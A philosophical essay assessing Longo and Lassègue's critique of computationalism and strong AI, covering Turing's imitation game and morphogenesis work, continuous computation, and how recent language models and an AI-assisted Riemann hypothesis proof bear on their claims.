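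The artificial intelligence researcher Jacques Pitrat objected that complicated programs often don't behave the same way twice, especially when they interact with a changing environment. Longo answered that programmers treat such variation as an accident to eliminate, whereas unpredictability is essential to the theory of continuous systems. He considers a computer connected to a physical source of random noise to be a different machine. That reply doesn't help much against computationalists, who readily allow for chance in the mind.

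Longo's better argument is that rounding changes the causes at work. A computer has to round the numbers in a continuous model, and in an unstable system each rounding acts as a small disturbance. Computed with a fixed number of digits, the logistic map must eventually return to an earlier value and then repeat the same cycle, whereas a typical exact sequence never repeats. For some systems, mathematicians can prove that every computed path stays close to some exact path, though usually not the one that begins at the same point. But Longo stresses that many exact paths have no computed path close to them. He therefore calls the computer's result an imitation of the process rather than an approximation.

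But a simulated mind doesn't need to follow the same path as a particular person. If a stray electron had changed what someone thought about this morning, they would still have been thinking. Longo himself says that when a simulation and a physical system follow different paths on the first run, neither path is more realistic than the other. His argument counts against predicting or copying an individual brain exactly, but computationalism is not the claim that either is possible.

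To rule out computationalism, Longo and Lassègue would have to show that thinking depends on differences too small to measure, but much of it seems not to. People reliably get 12 when they add 7 and 5, even though the molecules in their brains never move in the same way twice. Longo observes that a living brain stabilises its own instabilities, with help from the body and its surroundings, and that it is extraordinarily good at producing things that stay the same. Similarly, in Turing's model of morphogenesis, the spacing of the peaks on the ring depends on the reaction and diffusion rates, while tiny fluctuations determine where the peaks appear. A simulation with different fluctuations would therefore put the peaks elsewhere but still produce the same kind of pattern.

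Turing also thought that digital computers could help with the study of morphogenesis. At the end of the 1952 paper, he wrote that nobody could hope for a general theory of how one pattern develops into another, but that a computer might make it possible to work out a few particular cases. He later used the Manchester computer to study patterns in plants. Longo and Lassègue mention the restriction to particular cases as a limit of the machine, but Turing attributed it to the difficulty of the mathematics. Franceschelli (2020) emphasises in *And the Rod Starts to Swing* that Turing's approach to biology included both numerical computation and analytical theory. Longo and Lassègue are right to insist that an embryo isn't a computer, but Turing's work does show that he thought he could use a discrete machine to learn something about continuous growth.

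### Computing without discrete steps

Even if thinking depends on continuous change, it may still be computation. Bournez and Campagnolo (2009), in *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations*, describe machines and mathematical models whose states change continuously as they compute. Engineers at MIT built one such machine, the differential analyser, under Vannevar Bush in 1931, and the mathematician Claude Shannon published a mathematical model of it ten years later. With a suitable definition of computing a result, Shannon's model computes the same functions of continuous quantities that a digital machine can compute to any desired accuracy. Other researchers have shown that some systems of differential equations can simulate a Turing machine.

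Some of these models resemble brains more than they resemble a clerk with a notebook. In a network that the physicist John Hopfield proposed in 1984, each artificial nerve cell has a continuously varying level of activity. The network settles into a stable state from any starting point. These states can serve as memories, so that part of a stored pattern brings back the rest. Bournez and Campagnolo also discuss networks whose cells communicate through the timing of their impulses. The effect of earlier signals fades quickly in these models, a restriction taken from biology that prevents chaotic behaviour. Continuous systems therefore need not behave like the logistic map, and concluding that one is unpredictable requires evidence about that particular system.

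Longo and Lassègue can reply that they mean computation in Turing's sense, the rewriting of discrete signs. Their argument then applies only to people who think the mind is a discrete-state machine. Longo shows some sympathy for continuous alternatives. He suggests that systems combining continuous change with discrete algorithms may lead away from the myth that everything is computation, and he looks forward to people inventing a new kind of machine.

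Computationalists who say that a continuous process can be a computation have to explain why a brain computes and a swinging pendulum doesn't. Bournez and Campagnolo leave open which continuous systems count as computers. But this is a question about how to define computation, and Turing's work on embryos doesn't settle it.

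## Why does he reject strong AI, and does today's AI answer him?

In the imitation game, which Turing introduced in his 1950 article, a man and a woman exchange typed messages with an interrogator in another room, who tries to work out which of them is the woman. The woman tries to help the interrogator, while the man tries to mislead, for instance by inventing a feminine hairstyle for himself. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Later in the article he gave the woman's part to a man, and most readers have since pictured a contest between a machine and a human of either sex. Turing expected that by about 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

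Lassègue thinks the man and the woman in Turing's game are the key to the article, though most commentators treat them as preliminary. He argued this in 1996 in "What Kind of Turing Test did Turing have in Mind?", and he and Longo restate it in their 2020 essay. For the game to make its point, readers have to imagine being an interrogator who can't tell the players apart. But to imagine a game between a man, a woman and a machine at all, they also have to keep the players apart in their own minds. Turing therefore asks his readers to be both able and unable to tell the players apart physically. On this view, the conditions for setting up the game prevent it from achieving its declared aim of making people and suitably programmed computers indistinguishable.

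Longo and Lassègue compare Turing's 1950 article on the imitation game with his 1936 work, in which he used only computation to show that some things can't be computed. They say that in the 1950 article, too, sticking strictly to the computational model of the mind leads to something outside it, namely the difference between the sexes, and with it the body. In *Doing Justice to the Imitation Game*, Lassègue concludes that the article is a work in progress on the notion of form, which links it to Turing's 1952 paper on morphogenesis. He doesn't consider it the "Magna Charta" of strong AI, the claim that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind.

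### Who knows what

The contradiction disappears if the interrogator and the reader are different people with different information. In a drug trial, patients don't know whether they are taking the drug or a sugar pill, but somebody keeps a list of who takes which, because the trial would be useless without it. Turing claimed only that the interrogator might be unable to identify the players from typed answers. He set bodily differences aside, without claiming to erase them, because he wanted to separate people's physical capacities from their intellectual ones.

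Lassègue could fall back on a weaker argument. Turing wants readers, who know that one player is a machine, to draw a conclusion about it from the failure of an interrogator who doesn't know this. Lassègue could ask why readers should accept the verdict of someone who knows less than they do. This is a reasonable doubt about the test as evidence, but it would be just as reasonable if all the human players were men.

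Turing's earlier version of the game also counts against Lassègue's reading. In 1948 he described a judge who plays chess against two opponents, an ordinary player and a person following written rules, whom Turing called a "paper machine". He said he had tried something like this. Both opponents are human, so the game doesn't need a bodily difference between them, let alone a sexual one.

Other philosophers have also discussed the man and the woman in Turing's test. Kind's *Computing Machinery and Sexual Difference* examines the test's "sexed presuppositions", and several writers think that having to impersonate a woman makes the test harder. In *Imitating Gender as a Measure for Artificial Intelligence*, Shah and Warwick (2016) list Lassègue among those who stress gender, but they object that none of these writers explains what they mean by it. In *Distinguishing AI from Male/Female Dialogue*,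 they report on text conversations in which interrogators got the sex of a hidden person wrong half the time, so typing seems to conceal a person's sex about as well as Turing's test requires.

Longo and Lassègue also suggest that hiding the players in the game served as camouflage for Turing, as a man who had to conceal his homosexuality in the suspicious climate of the Cold War. They write that it is as if in 1950 he had already imagined his interrogation of 1952, when the police questioned him and a court convicted him. They even think that some readers take the computational model at face value out of a decent wish to protect him. Nothing in the article confirms this interpretation. Turing was also fairly open with his friends about his sexuality, and he told the police about his relationship with another man while they were investigating a burglary at his house.

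### Other readings of the game

On the usual reading, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, Turing found the question whether machines can think too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a more precise one about how well a computer could do in the imitation game. Lassègue's "Doing Justice" appeared in *Parsing the Turing Test* (Epstein, Roberts and Beber, 2008). In the foreword to that volume, the philosopher Daniel Dennett presents the test as one that ought to satisfy sceptics, because anything that passed it would surely be a thinker. Failing the test wouldn't show that a machine can't think. Turing recognised that an intelligent machine might do badly, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains.

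The philosopher Diane Proudfoot agrees with Lassègue that Turing didn't hold a computational theory of mind, but for a different reason. In 1948 Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept" and said that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. Proudfoot infers that for Turing intelligence depends partly on how people respond, as some philosophers say colour does. If so, no program could be enough for intelligence by itself. Her reading would explain why Turing based his test on an interrogator's judgement instead of setting the machine puzzles, and it is better supported by his writings than Lassègue's. But Turing's remark is about when we regard something as intelligent, which may differ from when it is intelligent. Her reading is also little help to someone who denies that machines can think, since a machine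 that did well enough in the imitation game would count as thinking.

Others place Turing closer to computationalism. Goncalves (2020) argues that he believed in a mechanical mind-brain and intended to build a digital replica of it. Greif, in *Laws of Form and the Force of Function*, sees both the game and the work on morphogenesis as showing how much Turing's computational method could do, which removes the contrast Lassègue draws between computation and form. Greif also quotes a 1952 broadcast in which Turing said he wasn't interested in the fact that the brain has the consistency of cold porridge. Turing suggested calling machines that pass the test "Grade A" machines rather than saying that they think. That caution supports Lassègue's view that Turing wasn't setting out a program for strong AI, but the porridge remark makes it hard to believe that the body was his real subject.

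### Playing the game in 2025

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists in San Diego, published *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* in 2025. Their interrogators exchanged text messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. When Jones and Bergen told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person who knew internet slang, interrogators picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time. They picked it 36 per cent of the time without that instruction, and picked ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23 per cent of the time. Jones and Bergen had to know who was who to count the results, but their knowledge did not help the interrogators.

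A machine can now pass for a human in a short typed conversation, about 25 years later than Turing predicted. If Dennett's reading is right, GPT-4.5 can think. But the same model did far worse when it wasn't told to adopt a persona, and it is hard to see how an instruction to use slang could give it the ability to think. The experiment is better evidence of how people judge strangers online than of understanding.

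Success at the imitation game doesn't refute Lassègue either, because he never predicted that machines would fail. He and Longo object to treating the game as a test one can simply apply to settle what the mind is. They also contrast messages sent through a printer with living speech, which always takes place between people in a space, and success by text alone doesn't change that contrast.

Strong AI could be true even if Turing had rejected it. To argue against it directly, Lassègue and Longo need to say what machines lack.

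### Calculus in 0s and 1s

Lassègue and Longo devote chapter 5 of their 2025 book to the new artificial intelligence, with sections on the brain, on novelty and on the control of meaning. This technology is the neural network, a program made of simple units with adjustable connections. Training uses calculus to change the strengths of these connections, called weights. For example, a network with a single weight w multiplies any number it receives by w. If it should turn 2 into 6, its squared error is (2w − 6)², which changes with w at the rate 8w − 24. If w starts at 1, the rate is −16, so increasing w will reduce the error. Moving w by a tenth of that rate in the opposite direction gives 2.6, and repeating the step with the new rate gives 2.92, close to the correct value of 3. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, have billions of weights.

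Since w can vary continuously, this looks like a counterexample to the claim that computers only rewrite discrete signs. Lassègue and Longo reply in the book that deep learning (training networks with many layers) does use continuous mathematics, but that everything must finally become strings of 0s and 1s. They are right, since a computer does calculus by arithmetic on rounded numbers.

But rounding matters only if the lost differences matter, and in language models they seem not to matter much. Engineers often round the weights of a finished model to eight binary digits each, enough for 256 values, and the model works almost as well as before. So these models' abilities with language don't depend on infinitely fine distinctions.

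Longo (2019), in *Des hommes et des machines*, points to another limit. Shai Ben-David and colleagues had proved that the standard axioms of set theory can't settle whether a certain learning problem has a solution. Longo concludes that no uniform method can calculate the best values that machine learning is meant to find. But that problem involves all the real numbers between 0 and 1, and a computer, as Longo himself insists, only ever handles finitely many strings.

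### Patterns that mean nothing

However one colours the numbers from 1 to 9 red or blue, three equally spaced numbers will have the same colour. Any record of nine days therefore contains three equally spaced days that were all wet or all dry, even if the weather was random. Bartel van der Waerden and Frank Ramsey proved general theorems of this kind around 1930. Longo and Lassègue draw on work by Calude and Longo to argue that as databases grow, the correlations in them are increasingly likely to come from chance, and so to predict nothing.

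They overstate the theorems when they say that any given correlation must appear in every large enough database. The theorem about nine days guarantees either three wet days or three dry ones but doesn't determine which, and a desert record might contain no wet days. They are still right that large databases must contain meaningless patterns.

The standard remedy is to test a pattern on data that wasn't used to find it. Suppose 1,024 people each predict a different one of the 1,024 possible results of ten coin tosses. One of them is certain to get all ten right, but that person has only one chance in 1,024 of doing it again, so a second test will almost certainly show that the first success was luck. The argument works well against the journalist Chris Anderson, who claimed in 2008 that big data would make scientific theory obsolete. It doesn't show that machines can't learn from data. However,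 new data from the same source can share the peculiarities of the original data, so a system may pass the second test and still fail when conditions change.

### Hurricanes and new ideas

Longo, in *La créativité du vivant face à l’émergence des corrélations*, applies these worries to language models. Such a model gives each possible next word a probability. After "Marie's favourite dish is", "pizza" should get a higher probability than "wood". A program that always picked the most likely word would give the same answer every time, so developers let it choose at random among the few most likely words, favouring the more probable ones. Longo says that developers added this randomness to create an illusion of creativity.

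Lassègue compares a language model's output with hurricanes and clouds. A cloud may have a new shape, and someone may recognise an aunt's profile in it, but the cloud isn't being creative. Similarly, he argues, people find meaning in a model's sentences because those sentences are based on meaningful ones that other people wrote. In his view, human invention involves risk and a history. A jazz singer takes a risk by changing a few notes of a standard in front of an audience, and the astronomers who put the sun at the centre of the planets adopted a viewpoint that they couldn't have deduced from the data.

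Longo is right that randomness isn't creativity, but he misleadingly describes a language model as searching a huge network of existing phrases. A trained model calculates probabilities from its weights, even for sentences nobody has written, and doesn't need to look anything up. It can calculate these probabilities well only if training has captured something more general than particular phrases.

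His idea of novelty comes from biology. Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, argue that evolution creates ecological niches that nobody could have listed beforehand. Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, similarly distinguish merely unpredictable output from true novelty, which changes the space of possibilities. A language model has a fixed vocabulary, so in principle one could list every text of a given length that it could produce. But the same list would include every novel of that length that people will ever write with those words. If novelty exists in literature, it must lie in what the texts mean rather than in which strings are possible, so the argument depends on whether a machine can mean anything.

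Longo's claims about mathematics are easier to test. He writes that every new proof requires new concepts and structures. Citing a 2023 paper by Oldenburg, he also says that language models can't produce proofs by contradiction, which assume the opposite of a statement and derive an absurdity. These proofs supposedly need longer chains of connections than the models can handle. His claim that models can't produce them was doubtful even at the time, since chatbots could already write the classic proof by contradiction that the square root of 2 isn't a fraction.

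On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The newsletter Understanding AI (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that he found it with the company's model, Claude. Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

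If every new proof requires new concepts, then Alpöge and Claude must have invented some. Longo could credit them all to Alpöge, but that is hard to reconcile with Alpöge's own account. Otherwise he has to accept either that a machine can help invent concepts or that a great proof can lack new ones. The proof also can't be a spurious correlation, because Lean would have rejected it.

These are Longo's claims, and Lassègue didn't sign them. Their joint account of computers still holds, because Lean checks a proof by applying formal rules to strings, whatever the strings are about. But the proof shows that rewriting strings can do much more mathematics than their emphasis on its limits suggests.

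### The brain and the jam jar

According to Longo, a brain, unlike a computer in its metal box, doesn't work in isolation. A child learns to catch a ball by anticipating where it will be, and ignores its colour. An eagle spots a mouse behind a bush 200 metres away but ignores a photograph of one a metre away. In both cases, the details that matter depend on what the child or eagle is trying to do. A child can learn a good deal about cats by nervously stroking one, whereas the networks Longo describes needed thousands or millions of pictures. He thinks the absence of meaning leads to mistakes such as taking yellow and black stripes for a school bus.

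He also observes that the same artificial network can learn to recognise voices or faces, while the brain areas for hearing and vision are built differently from each other. But he acknowledges that one part of the brain can take over another's work, which suggests that brain tissue is fairly adaptable too.

Visual perception is still a weak point for AI models. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, built from ones that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with these than with text.

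That pattern fits Longo's account, but it doesn't establish his explanation. The 73 per cent is a share of the mistakes, not the rate at which models misread pictures, and the best models got most of the exam right without a body, hunger or fear. Models may misread pictures because they lose detail when converting them into numbers, rather than because they fail to understand them. In that case, better conversion would help.

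The Riemann proof has more to do with understanding, at least if understanding mathematics means being able to use its concepts on an unsolved problem. By that standard, the proof is good evidence that Claude understands some advanced mathematics. But for Lassègue and Longo, signs get their meaning from communities that keep reworking it, and Longo traces meaning back to the movements of a living body. No proof or exam score could show that a machine has or lacks this kind of meaning. To use the point against strong AI, they would have to show that thinking requires such meaning, not just that human thinking comes with it.

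### Handing over decisions

Lassègue's most recent contribution is more about what people give up to machines than about what machines are. In the collection *Penser l'intelligence artificielle*, Alombert, Leveau-Vallier and Loreaux (2025) placed Longo's chapter on language models in the historical part and Lassègue's chapter, whose title means "Delegation to machines and dispossession of the self", in the part on politics.

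He and Longo had discussed one such case in 2020, the blockchain, a shared digital record meant to replace banks, courts and other intermediaries with software. Turing's work implies that no program can check every other program for errors, so somebody eventually has to decide how to repair a fault. Longo and Lassègue object that the people who decide have no democratic mandate, because the system was supposed to make such decisions unnecessary. A similar case had already arisen in 2016, when an attacker exploited a flaw in a program on the Ethereum blockchain and diverted currency worth tens of millions of dollars. Developers and users agreed to rewrite the record to get the money back, but a minority who thought the code should stand kept using the old record.
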